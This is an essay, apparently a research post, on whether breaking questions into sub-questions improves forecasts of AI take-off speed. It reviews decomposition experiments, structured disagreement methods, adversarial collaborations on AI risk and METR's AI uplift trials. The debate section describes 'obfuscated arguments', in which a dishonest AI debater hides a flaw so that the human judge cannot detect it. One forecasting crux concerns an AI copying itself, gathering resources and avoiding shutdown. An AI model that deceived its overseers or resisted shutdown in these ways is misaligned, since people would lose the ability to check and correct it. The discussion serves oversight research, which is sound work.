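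Among those who changed their forecasts, the average Brier score improved by 0.05. It is unclear whether breaking the question down caused the improvement, because there was no comparison group that just spent another ten minutes reconsidering. The people who changed their forecasts may also have had more reason to doubt them.

The study covers only three events. If May had surprised everyone, all 96 scores would have changed together, so the 288 forecasts provide much less evidence than forecasts of 288 separate events would.

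In Christiano's procedure, the forecaster combines her answers to the parts and adopts the result as her current belief. Most of these participants didn't do that when left to themselves. A take-off forecaster who expands a sub-question and then answers the root question by intuition may give the same answer as before.

### How often do good forecasters do it?

Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner think that breaking questions down is a key to superforecasters' success. They named the habit after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who was good at estimating unknown quantities from rough guesses about their parts.

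In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to score 55,463 explanations for sixty patterns of reasoning. People had written the explanations for their forecasts in a tournament between 2011 and 2015. One pattern was breaking the main problem into sub-problems, solving each, and combining the results. The researchers expected this pattern to accompany more accurate forecasts, but it appeared in fewer than 1% of the explanations, so they left it out of the analysis.

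The study therefore can't show whether decomposition helps, and it doesn't show that forecasters seldom use it. Half of the explanations were 35 words or shorter, which is hardly enough room for one sub-question, and people may divide a problem into parts without writing them down.

Other forecasters had rated 5,190 of the explanations that Karvetski and colleagues studied. Longer explanations got much better ratings, with a correlation of 0.62 between the rating and the square root of the word count, but length was almost unrelated to the accuracy of the forecast. A long, carefully laid out tree of sub-questions may also impress readers because of its length.

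Readers' ratings tracked accuracy more closely in a second set of forecasts, with a correlation of 0.19 compared with 0.07 in the first, although readers still preferred longer explanations.

### Sub-questions for AI forecasters

The test closest to Christiano's method used AI. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) built a system that writes forecasting questions and later checks the answers. The questions covered events in the last months of 2025, such as whether a regulator would approve a drug or whether a bill would become law.

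The researchers, who work at the forecasting company FutureSearch, picked 500 of these questions at random. For each one, an AI system wrote three to five sub-questions that it expected to be informative. GPT-5 researched and forecast the sub-questions, and Gemini 3 Pro read the sub-questions, research and forecasts before forecasting the original question. Gemini combined the answers by judgement instead of multiplying them, as in Ought's program with its counter at one.

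Adding sub-questions improved the Brier score from 0.141 to 0.132. For comparison, using Gemini 3 Pro instead of GPT-5 for the final forecast improved the score on the full set of questions from 0.149 to 0.134. The improvement from sub-questions was therefore somewhat more than half as large as the improvement from switching models.

The improvement could be luck, although Bosse and colleagues call it significant. They repeatedly resampled the 500 questions, and the forecasts with sub-questions did better in 94.4% of the samples. That is just short of the usual 95% standard, even for a one-sided test, which checks only for improvement.

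A Brier score depends on both calibration and how well forecasts separate events that will happen from those that won't. Sub-questions reduced the model's calibration error from 0.026 to 0.008, so its probabilities more closely matched how often events happened. But its separation score, where higher is better, fell from 0.091 to 0.083, so the model was, if anything, slightly worse at telling which events would happen.

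This is a little disappointing, because we might hope that sub-questions would reveal facts about each event. Better calibration can come from a general correction, such as lowering every forecast. All the models tested gave probabilities that were too high, averaging 37% to 42% when only 29% of the events happened. Reading about several things that each had to go right may have made Gemini 3 Pro lower its forecasts in general, though the researchers didn't test this.

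The forecasts with sub-questions also had other advantages. GPT-5 did several times as much research for them, and did most of the additional research two days later, when there was more news. The researchers used sub-questions to add effort, so they could check that more effort led to better forecasts on their questions.

### Better thinking or just more of it?

A reader of *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak* argued that people who have to break a question down will usually think about it longer, so a positive result in any study of decomposition may only show that thinking longer helps.

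The objection applies to most of the studies above. In the 1975 study, the people who answered several small questions probably spent more time on each problem than those who answered a single question. In the Spanish experiment, everyone gave the direct forecast first and had more time to think before estimating the parts.

But extra thought can't easily explain why decomposition often made estimates worse on the more ordinary problems in the 1994 experiments. If people had benefited only from thinking longer, those estimates should have improved too, or at least stayed about the same. The way errors combine when estimates are multiplied explains both results.

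There is also some evidence that effort alone does little to improve accuracy. The length of an explanation, a crude sign of effort, hardly predicted the accuracy of individual forecasts. In the same tournament, organisers randomly assigned some people to training in probability, including how to compare an event with similar past ones. Among newcomers, the trained forecasters wrote longer explanations, averaging 42.5 words compared with 29.0, but weren't significantly more accurate. However, forecasters who generally wrote more tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.24), perhaps because they were keener or knew more.

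A list of sub-questions is useful if it keeps a forecaster working on take-off for a month when she would otherwise have given up after an hour, so in practice she may not care why decomposition works. But the reason matters when she decides how to spend that month, because she could read about past technologies or ask more people for their forecasts instead of answering sub-questions.

A fair test would allow the same amount of time for each forecast, whether or not the forecaster breaks the question down. *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak* suggests that four forecasters could do this in under six hours. They would split 70 forecasts between them and spend 20 minutes on each, choosing at random whether to break the question down.

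This test would take few resources, but it would probably be too small to detect an effect. If the scores varied as much as those of Bosse and colleagues, 35 forecasts of each kind could reliably detect only a difference larger than about 0.1, whereas sub-questions improved Gemini 3 Pro's score by 0.009. Even if the same forecaster answered every question both ways, researchers would need roughly 1,600 questions for an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small. People wouldn't have the patience to answer that many, but an AI forecaster could, and researchers could give it the same research budget with and without sub-questions.

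Another reader of the post thought decomposition might be harmful if it makes people divide up a problem in an unnatural way, because they may then spend their time on somebody else's sub-questions instead of their own. In the tests of people's estimates and of the three events in 2019, the researchers chose the sub-questions. A take-off forecaster has to choose her own, which should suit her better, but these tests don't show how well people do it. Shah has pointed out that finding the right sub-questions may be the hardest step.

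### Are the parts of take-off easier to judge?

Take-off speed seems to meet the conditions under which decomposition helped in 1994, since hardly anyone has a reliable feel for the answer and serious estimates range from months to decades. But decomposition helped because people knew more about the parts than about the whole. For example, most people have a rough idea of how many cars there are, even if they have never thought about how many tyres drivers buy.

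A reader of *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak* gave the example of bookmakers, who can work out a team's chance of winning the World Cup from its chances in each match. They can learn from the results of thousands of earlier matches. A take-off forecaster has similar data for a few of her sub-questions, such as how fast computing power has been growing or how long it takes to build a chip factory.

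Other parts are at least as hard to estimate as the whole. One example is the last gap in Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast, where their range reached a million years. Few people have any intuition about this gap, and it is the sort of unfamiliar part that Goodwin and Wright warned about.

Expanding a branch will therefore probably improve a forecaster's answer if the new sub-questions are more familiar than the old one, or if somebody has measured something relevant. If they are less familiar, she may do better to leave the original question as a single guess with a wide range. Christiano's second update might still make such an expansion worthwhile, but these experiments don't directly support that, because they tested answers to particular questions and not whether people's intuitions improved over time.

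The experiments also had known answers, which matters most for choosing how to combine the parts. The rule that did worst in the Spanish experiment seems the most logical, and the researchers could discover that it was less accurate than a direct guess only by scoring it a month later. Take-off modellers face a similar choice between formulas that link faster programming to faster research, but they can't check which formulas are less accurate than guessing until take-off is well under way.

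## Can forecasters who disagree settle it through sub-questions?

Two forecasters who disagree about take-off could compare their trees of sub-questions. People usually hope to trace the disagreement to smaller ones and settle those. This can work if the forecasters have similar intuitions but have seen different evidence. In *Argument, intuition, and recursion*, Christiano says it often fails because their intuitions differ on an enormous number of sub-questions, and they can't hope to settle more than a tiny fraction.

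He suggests a different procedure for two people, Alice and Bob, and an observer, Judy, who wants to know the answer. Alice or Bob can also play Judy's part.

1. Alice explains her answer to the root question in terms of her answers to simpler sub-questions.
2. Bob says which of those answers he disagrees with. For each one, they check that they mean the same thing by the sub-question, exchange brief arguments, and take each other's opinion into account.
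3. They pick the most significant disagreement that is left and repeat the first two steps for that sub-question.
4. They stop going down when they have no significant disagreements about anything further below, perhaps because the question is now so simple that Judy can judge it directly.
5. If they still disagree about the question they have reached, Judy decides.
6. Whoever predicted Judy's answer badly corrects the intuition responsible. Both also reconsider how much to trust each other on questions of that kind.
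7. They start again from the root question.

On the next round they may pass quickly through almost the same disagreements, but sooner or later they will take a different turn.

### A dispute about take-off

Suppose Alice expects a fast take-off by Christiano's test and Bob expects a slow one. Their answers, which are invented, look like this:

| Question | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Will take-off be fast? | 70% | 30% |
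| Will AI do a lot of paid work while it is still clearly worse than people? | 20% | 75% |
| Will regulation hold back the use of new AI for more than five years? | 60% | 50% |

They choose the question about paid work because they differ most on it and both think it matters. Alice says an AI that gets one task in twenty wrong saves a company very little, since somebody has to check everything it does. Bob says checking is much quicker than doing the work. They narrow the question to whether checking usually takes less than half as long as doing the work. Judy looks at how translators and programmers use AI and concludes that it does.

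Alice raises her answer about paid work to 50% and lowers her probability of a fast take-off to 60%. She also asks why she was wrong about checking. Perhaps she is a mathematician, and checking a proof can take her as long as writing one. If so, she has probably underestimated how much flawed AI can help in other jobs, including chip design. She should give Bob's opinion more weight on questions about ordinary offices, though not necessarily on questions about mathematics.

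In the comments on *Argument, intuition, and recursion*, a reader asked Christiano how this differed from the usual tree of arguments and counterarguments. He distinguished between settling each disagreement for its effect on the answer to the main question and using it as an observation that can improve people's intuitions. Following twenty paths down a large tree might hardly change the forecast directly, but it would show Alice and Bob whose intuitions had been better, and about what.

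Judy matters because Alice and Bob can observe her conclusions but can't observe take-off. Each time they disagree, they are making different predictions about what she will believe after hearing the arguments. They only need to notice who keeps predicting her correctly, so they don't have to think each other rational or agree on what counts as a good argument.

### How the disagreement can end

Christiano describes two ways for Alice and Bob to reach agreement, one of which is convergence, where each gradually absorbs the other's intuitions. He warns that this may take as long as it took them to develop those intuitions, possibly years, though that is still far less time than going through the whole tree of sub-questions.

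The other is mutual respect, and here they don't have to understand each other's intuitions. Suppose Alice gives a probability *a* that Judy will accept a claim, and Bob gives *b*. If we score their predictions by Brier score, the midpoint between them always beats the average of their two scores by

(*a* − *b*)² / 4

If Alice predicts 80% and Bob predicts 20%, the midpoint scores 0.09 better than they do on average. For example, if Judy accepts the claim, Alice scores 0.04 and Bob scores 0.64, an average of 0.34, while the midpoint scores 0.25. So if they keep disagreeing by this much, at least one of them would clearly do better by moving to the midpoint. Someone who notices this and wants to be right will move, even without knowing why the other person's predictions are better.

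People can also be stubborn, in which case Judy can choose her own weights. She might side mostly with Alice because Alice has usually been right, or use the midpoint if neither deserves more trust.

Christiano thinks the procedure would sometimes work better with bets. Suppose Alice and Bob are each 80% sure that Judy will side with them over the other. Judy offers each of them $100 if she does, in return for $200 if she doesn't. Each expects to gain $40 on average, so both accept. Judy makes $100 whichever side she takes, so she is paid for her time listening and has no financial reason to favour either side. If Alice and Bob aren't willing to bet at such different odds, they don't disagree enough to be worth her time. The bets only work if both of them care what Judy thinks and will pay to influence it.

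The procedure's main limit is that Alice and Bob learn, at best, what follows from Judy's beliefs and standards of evidence. If Judy wrongly assumes that factories always take ten years to build, Alice and Bob will learn to predict her mistake. They might reach a different answer with someone else in Judy's place.

They can also get stuck over evidence. If Bob says he has seen an unpublished measurement of the speed of AI research, Alice may suspect him of mentioning only the figures that suit him. Under the procedure, Judy decides whether to believe him. One reader of Christiano's essay described a more innocent version of the problem, in which people remember researching a question for hours and reaching a fair conclusion, but can't remember the evidence. They can't list the sub-questions behind their answer, so they feel it is unfair to be asked to give that answer up.

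Another reader doubted that people can always break their views down. Some rely on broad intuitions they can't divide into parts, and a particular way of dividing the problem may already be based on one side's view of it.

### Yudkowsky and Christiano look for a sub-question

In their 2021 online exchanges, Christiano and Yudkowsky didn't have a Judy. They argued about evolution, but also looked for a question that events in the next few years could settle.

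Yudkowsky thought this was hard because, although he expected an abrupt end and Christiano expected smooth growth throughout, both would forecast the next few years largely by extending existing trends. Christiano also thought a lot about investment and revenue, while Yudkowsky said he cared much less about these and hadn't tried to become an expert on them.

Christiano believed he and Yudkowsky would disagree about almost any quantity if they were precise enough, but each thought the other should go first. Christiano offered to bet on anything and listed areas where he expected Yudkowsky to forecast badly, including how often measurable trends break, how fast spending on AI would grow, and whether AI profits would come from areas that were already almost as profitable. Yudkowsky suggested instead that Christiano write down his view of the next five years, so that he could get credit for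 it later even if no one bet against him.

Christiano and Yudkowsky tried sub-questions about machine translation and romantic chatbots. Christiano guessed that the value of machine translation would grow closer to twofold than tenfold each year. He would have been fairly surprised if romantic chatbots earned $1 billion a year before self-driving cars earned $10 billion. Yudkowsky's first impression was that chatbots would reach $1 billion before cars could drive themselves freely. But he mainly expected jumps in what AI could do and how widely people used it, and he wasn't sure anyone could charge much for better translation, so revenue was a poor test of his view.

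The most useful thing they found was probably Christiano's distinction between jumps in proportion to earlier spending and jumps far beyond it. He would not be very surprised if an industry that spent $1 billion a year on research went suddenly from no profit to $1 billion a year. But he thought it would be crazy if someone spent $1 billion and then earned $100 billion a year, or spent $100 million and then took over the world. So they disagreed about whether the first working version of a new kind of AI would be enough to take over the world, or whether a giant company would have to improve it for years first. That question is much narrower than take-off speed, but chatbot revenue provides little evidence about it.

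They also criticised each other's reasoning. Yudkowsky thought that people who expect gradual change had been surprised by AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, and had then found a measure on which progress looked smooth. He expected someone could find such a measure for the end of the world too. Christiano replied that if nobody can tell in advance which measures will be smooth, Yudkowsky should give lower odds than Christiano does on any particular trend continuing, so the two should find plenty to bet on. He suspected that Yudkowsky relied too much on papers and press releases and didn't know enough about what was happening in the industry.

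Christiano also thought it important that his view of advanced AI led to predictions about the near future, while Yudkowsky's apparently didn't. Yudkowsky could still be right, since someone can be right about an abrupt event without knowing much about the years before it. But if he is wrong, what happens in those years will provide little evidence of it.

By then Christiano wasn't sure that betting was a good use of their time, though he thought it more promising than going over the arguments, which was very slow. They later found one question on which their forecasts differed, about AI and the mathematics olympiad. A Judy might have helped them sooner, because they could have disagreed about what she would conclude about first versions of new technologies without finding an event in the next five years on which their predictions differed.

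### Eight weeks of organised disagreement

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues made a more systematic attempt in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). They brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which they defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well.

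Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a call with someone from the other group to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes. They and the organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The organisers turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all with answers due by 2030.

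The sceptics' median probability of catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them said this was because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one of the six mentioned a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans arrived, which is the kind of reason the project was meant to produce.

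One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median sceptic 1%. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between two typical opponents' forecasts from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

This is less discouraging than it sounds, because a sceptic who starts at 0.1% can't coherently expect to move far. The average of her possible future forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, has to equal her present one, so she can give at most a 10% chance to her forecast ever rising above 1%. The organisers also asked about each crux separately, and several surprising answers together might have moved people much further.

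The two groups seemed to understand each other at least partly. In a survey at the end, each could list most of the other's main arguments. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)* noticed that the sceptics' summary of the concerned side left out the first claim on that side's own list, that survival requires many things to go right. The sceptics' own list began with the claim that extinction requires many things to go wrong, so each group had divided the question into steps that made the other group's outcome look unlikely.

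Take-off speed was probably a large part of the disagreement. Both groups thought AI would very likely outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Rosenberg and colleagues say the sceptics' long gap between these two events still needs explaining.

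One sub-question was whether economic growth would exceed 15% in some year before 2070. The median concerned participant gave this a 43% chance, and the median sceptic gave it 2%. Settling it wouldn't make the groups agree about the risk of catastrophe. If such growth happened, the median sceptic would put that risk at 0.5%, and the median concerned participant would put it at 26%. The groups also disagreed about how much the growth should affect their estimates.

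Other findings suggest that the disagreement came partly from different intuitions about how to reason. The sceptics generally assumed that the world changes slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned participants gave these arguments more weight and often started from the fact that the arrival of humans led to the extinction of many other animals.

Both groups also said they would learn a lot if their own peers changed their minds. The median concerned participant would lower their estimate of the risk to 6% if leading alignment researchers became less worried, and the median sceptic would raise theirs to 1% if superforecasters became more worried. Participants therefore respected other people's judgement, but mostly that of people on their own side, whereas Christiano's second kind of agreement requires opponents to respect each other's judgement.

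*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from an earlier tournament. After four months of discussion, with rewards for sharing the best arguments, both experts and superforecasters held about the same views as when they started. Like Yudkowsky and Christiano, the two groups often agreed about the near future of AI but still disagreed about the long-run risk.

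Scientists who work with their opponents do somewhat better, perhaps because they can run experiments together. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated. The scholars rarely gave up their original theories, but some had learned when each side's explanation held.

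None of this tests Christiano's procedure directly, because the participants had no Judy and didn't repeatedly work down from the root question. He also expects convergence to take a very long time, so 80 hours may not have been enough. But a method that needs years of effort from both sides will rarely settle disagreements in time to help people prepare for take-off.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

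AI researchers have studied a similar procedure because they hope to use it in training. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei propose that two AI systems take turns making short statements, after which a human judges which of them gave the most true and useful information. They hope a person can judge a debate about a question too complicated to judge directly. Beth Barnes, who worked on debate at OpenAI, said on the AXRP podcast (2021) that it is closely related to Christiano's idea of amplification, which Ought's program implements in a simple form.

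Irving and colleagues argue by analogy with complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers, that a judge could in principle settle extremely hard questions through debate. They assume that both debaters play perfectly, so the honest one can always find the mistake in a dishonest argument.

Barnes and Christiano showed in 2020 why a debater might not be able to settle a disagreement through sub-questions. Suppose Alice presents a thousand-step argument for a false conclusion. Bob knows the conclusion is false, so at least one step must be wrong, but he can't tell which. If there is only one mistake, any step he challenges has a 99.9% chance of being right, and Judy, the judge, will almost certainly find nothing wrong with it. Barnes and Christiano called arguments like this obfuscated. Judy can't reject every argument that Bob says has a hidden flaw, because he could say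 the same about a sound one.

A computer can often show that a very large number isn't prime without finding any of its factors. If Alice says the number is prime, she can split her claim into a million smaller ones, each of the form "there is no factor between X and Y". Bob knows that at least one of these is false but may have no practical way to find it. He can still show Judy the calculation that proves Alice wrong, but in a dispute about take-off he may have only a strong feeling that her conclusion is false.

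The sceptics in the 2023 project were in a similar position. They distrusted long arguments for catastrophe but could not prove that any particular step was wrong.

In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed prover–estimator debate as a way around this problem. The prover divides a claim into sub-claims, and the estimator gives a probability for each. The prover then picks a sub-claim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that sub-claim until they reach one a human can judge.

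The estimator now only has to give probabilities that the prover can't show to be wrong, rather than find the flaw in the argument. If the prover has built an obfuscated argument and doesn't know where the flaw is either, it can't reliably pick out a bad estimate.

The proposal assumes that people can judge the smallest claims reliably and that training produces debaters that play well. Its most demanding assumption is stability, which means that small changes to the probabilities of the sub-claims don't change the answer to the main claim. A chain of a thousand necessary steps isn't stable. If the steps are independent, lowering the probability of each from 100% to 99.9% lowers the probability of the conclusion from 100% to about 37%. So even an honest prover needs an argument that still works when many of the estimates are slightly off.

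Nobody knows whether there is a stable argument about take-off speed. The simple model of AI research described earlier doesn't provide one if *r* is close to 1, the boundary between speeding up and slowing down. An honest prover would need good evidence that *r* is well above or below 1, or an argument that doesn't depend on *r*.

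## Can intuition improve without feedback from the world?

Someone forecasting AI take-off speed mostly corrects her guesses using her own arguments, which depend on other guesses. Her guesses and arguments can therefore come to agree perfectly and still be wrong.

### Consistent but wrong

Suppose regulation and factory construction will really delay the use of new AI by four years, and the forecaster first guesses ten. When she works through an argument, 80% of her answer comes from her current intuition and 20% from good measurements, which point to four years. She also leaves something out, which makes every answer half a year too short:

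new answer = 0.8 × current guess + 0.2 × 4 − 0.5

Each round, she corrects her intuition to match the new answer. Her guess falls from 10 years to 8.3, then to 6.9, drops below the right answer in the sixth round, and eventually settles at 1.5 years. Her argument then gives exactly the answer she guessed, so nothing prompts her to look for a mistake. The omission took only half a year off each answer, but her final guess is two and a half years too low.

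If half of each answer came from measurements, she would settle at three years, only one year off. If no part of her answers came from measurements, and she left nothing out, she would stay at ten years, and her intuition would match her argument from the start.

Checking for consistency is still worthwhile. If a forecaster estimates ten years by intuition and four by argument, at least one estimate must be wrong, and she may find an error without new evidence, such as counting the same delay twice. But she can't find a missing consideration this way if both estimates leave it out.

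### Two conditions for trusting an intuition

The psychologists Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), asked when an expert's intuition deserves trust. Kahneman had spent much of his career on experiments in which intuition failed, while Klein had studied firefighters and others who used it successfully. They expected to disagree but found that they agreed on most of it. They regard skilled intuition as a kind of recognition, in which something about a situation brings the answer to mind from memory. This requires two things:

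- The environment must be regular enough to offer cues that really do indicate what is happening or is about to happen.
- The person must have had enough opportunity to learn those cues.

Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could detect dangerous infections before blood tests did, though at first they couldn't explain how. Poker players also meet them, since skill improves their results over many hands even though luck decides some individual hands. Stock traders fail the first condition, because if public information could predict a share's price, the price would already reflect it.

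Kahneman and Klein think long-range political forecasting also fails the first condition. In Tetlock's early research, experts did no better at it than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein conclude that history is too complex to forecast and the task is "simply impossible". The evidence doesn't establish this, because the experts had few chances to learn from long-range forecasts, and that alone might explain their failure.

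Intuitions about take-off speed clearly fail the second condition, since nobody has seen a take-off. It is harder to say whether they fail the first. There may be reliable early signs of a fast take-off, but nobody has been able to learn what they are.

Christiano's method offers practice on arguments instead of events. Kahneman and Klein allow some role for this kind of practice, noting that an experienced fire commander has probably imagined many more fires than he has fought. But he learned from real fires how flames spread, and he can use that knowledge when he imagines new ones.

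A forecaster may still have good intuitions about parts of the question. Kahneman and Klein think most professionals are skilled at some of their tasks and not at others. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail. Similarly, an engineer who has supervised a hundred AI training runs may have reliable intuitions about whether the next one will work, but not about how quickly research will go once AI does all of it.

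Intuitions may feel equally strong whether or not they come from skill. Kahneman and Klein say that people can't tell the difference from the inside, and that confidence often depends on how well the information fits together rather than on how good it is. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how well each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were nearly worthless, but he still felt sure of them.

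Experience can even be misleading. Kahneman and Klein describe a doctor in the early twentieth century who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he was giving them the disease. Take-off forecasts could instead prevent what they predict. If warnings of a fast take-off persuade AI companies to slow down, forecasters may see gradual progress and conclude that the warnings were mistaken.

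### What a game of Go provides

Some computer programs improve by training a quick judgement to predict the result of slower thinking. Christiano (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, describes one such program, AlphaGo Zero, which plays the board game Go. It learns to judge quickly which move it will end up choosing and which player will win. Before each move, it uses both judgements to guide a search of 1,600 steps through possible continuations. It then trains the first judgement to predict the move that the search selected. Better judgements improve the next search, which gives the program better moves to learn from.

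This closely resembles Christiano's account of reasoning, with quick judgement corresponding to intuition and search to argument. He proposed training AI systems in a similar way, for example by having them break questions into pieces instead of searching through moves.

A reader pointed out that every game of Go eventually has a winner, which gives AlphaGo Zero a check on its judgements that Christiano's general scheme lacks. The result is useful even if both players move at random, because the rules still determine who won. If AlphaGo Zero overrates a certain kind of position, it will lose games from that position and learn to rate it lower. Christiano agreed that the program is in a real sense "better-grounded" than his scheme and more likely to be stable.

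Another reader asked whether the scheme was also grounded, since breaking questions into pieces has to stop somewhere. The process stops at an unaided guess. When a forecaster reaches the bottom of her tree of sub-questions and guesses how long a chip factory takes to build, she can work with that answer, but she has no result to check it against.

AlphaGo Zero can learn by playing against itself because the rules of Go fully determine who wins. A forecaster can also run thousands of simulated take-offs, as modellers do, but she has to write the rules herself. She will learn from the simulations what her assumptions imply, but if her assumption about chip production is wrong, it will be wrong in every simulation.

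### The economists' record

A reader of Christiano's essay on intuition similarly objected that if an experienced policy analyst can't predict how employers will respond to a higher minimum wage, people should be even worse at predicting take-off. The analyst had said that even Nobel Prize winners disagree about whether raising the minimum wage helps or hurts low-paid workers.

This is a strong objection, because governments have raised minimum wages many times and economists can study the results. Christiano himself used an economist as his example of how intuition improves.

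Two points partly answer this objection. The analyst wanted to know exactly how employers would adjust, whereas even a rough idea of whether take-off will last one year or twenty would be useful. The analyst had also learned that the effects depend heavily on circumstances, which is a good reason to give a wide range. A forecaster who studies the question and changes her answer from "three years" to "probably between one and ten" may have improved a great deal.

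Someone who guesses take-off speed without breaking it into sub-questions has no better feedback, but this shows only that guessing directly may be just as bad.

Another reader suggested testing this way of reasoning on other questions. Two people who disagree about how much to infer from chimps and humans would each state their approach generally enough to apply elsewhere. A third person, who didn't know the approaches, would then choose several cases with known outcomes to see which approach predicted them better. One approach might be to expect machines to improve abruptly wherever nature did. They could test this on flight and vision, though they would need to avoid using what they already know about aeroplanes and cameras. They would still need intuition to decide which cases resemble take-off.

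### A forecast about school mathematics

Christiano and Yudkowsky's 2021 discussions did produce one pair of forecasts that has since been tested. They concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly six-problem contest for the world's best school students. According to *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), Christiano gave less than an 8% chance that AI would perform well enough for a gold medal in any of the contests from 2022 to 2025, while Yudkowsky gave more than 16%.

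In July 2025, Google and OpenAI announced that their experimental language models had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. A forecasting market on the question later resolved to yes, and a reader reported that Christiano had confirmed the result.

Yudkowsky's forecast was better, but both men had thought the event unlikely. In the market's early days, a trader reported pushing the price down from 58% to 40%, which was still well above both forecasts.

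One result can't show much about which of two such forecasters is better. Yudkowsky had given AI winning gold twice the probability that Christiano had, so on this evidence alone, someone who trusted them equally beforehand should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one. If AI had failed, the odds would have favoured Christiano by only about 1.1 to one (0.92/0.84). Christiano thought even the two-to-one shift might be too large, because neither of them had thought very carefully about the question. Ten independent results as informative as this one would give odds of about a thousand to one, but they had found only one clear disagreement.

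Christiano also wrote in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of a fast take-off from 30% to 50%. Since he considered gold so unlikely, a failure should have lowered that probability only to about 28%. He said he would change his mind less if AI won gold in only some of the years and couldn't solve the hardest problems. AI won gold only in 2025 and failed to solve that year's hardest problem.

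The medal also depended on luck, as the research group Epoch AI explained in *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025). A coach of the American team rates the difficulty of each problem. AI solved the five problems rated between 5 and 25, but not the sixth, which was rated 50. The contest usually has two hard problems, but in 2025 it had only one, and only one other contest since 2000 had five problems rated 25 or lower. A year earlier, Google's AlphaProof had solved a problem rated 40 but only four problems in total. Epoch AI concluded that the 2025 medals showed AI had become more reliable, but were little evidence of whether it could do anything new.

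Christiano recognized before the contest that an easy set of problems could decide the outcome. He also said that the question tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. Companies had spent little on AI for proving theorems, so the result had little bearing on his main claim that progress is smooth where people spend a lot.

### How people judge AI's help

The effect of AI on the speed of research bears more directly on the take-off question, and people's intuitions about it have done poorly. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial in which 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well. For each task, the programmer forecast how long it would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin toss then determined whether they could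 use it.

For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, their answers and results correspond to these times with AI:

| | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Programmers' forecast before starting | 76 |
| Programmers' estimate after finishing the study | 80 |
| Forecast by economists | 61 |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | 62 |
| Measured | 119 |

The programmers had been working on their projects for five years on average, and after weeks of using AI on some tasks and not others, they still thought it had made them faster. One likely reason is that nobody does the same task twice. A programmer who finishes in two hours with AI never finds out how long the task would have taken without it, so even years of daily experience may provide little feedback on whether AI saves time.

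The trial was small and doesn't support a general conclusion about AI. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* assumes that the effect varies between studies as much as effects do in medicine and economics. On that assumption, a repeat of the trial could plausibly find anything from a 55% reduction in time to a 193% increase. But this uncertainty doesn't excuse the 16 programmers' misjudgment, because they were judging their own work.

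METR began another trial in August 2025 with newer AI tools and published the results in February 2026. Ten programmers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, with a range from 38% less to 9% more. Another 47 programmers took 4% less, with a range from 15% less to 9% more.

METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. As AI becomes more useful, fewer people will agree to work without it, so this kind of feedback will become harder to get as it becomes more important.

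Asking people is much easier. In METR's survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median answer was that AI let them do their tasks three times as fast, but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. These figures can differ because AI may save someone hours on a task they would otherwise have skipped, such as building a chart. METR looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could examine the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had exaggerated.

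METR's employees reported smaller gains than any other group in the survey. They knew about the first trial, so they may have learned to correct their intuitions. Or they may have overcorrected, or do work that AI helps with less. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation. If that explanation is right, people who have seen their intuitions fail once can make better guesses, even about work that nobody has measured.

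In November 2026, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* described a way around some of these problems. Each participant had up to eight hours to speed up the same AI training software. METR randomly assigned each of them one of two AI models, so nobody had to work without AI. People using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to do as well as people using the older Claude Opus 4.6 did in eight, which made them about 1.8 times as fast. The study was a pilot with a single task, but METR could repeat it with each new model and give forecasters regular results to predict.

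### Measuring the speed of AI research

The sub-question of how strongly AI speeds up AI research now has some measurements too, including several from Anthropic. The company reported that people contributing to its software merge eight times as much code. A July 2026 METR note inferred from this that the productivity of Anthropic's researchers had plausibly more than doubled. Anthropic also estimated how much faster its models' benchmark scores were improving, most recently in a report on Haiku 5.5.

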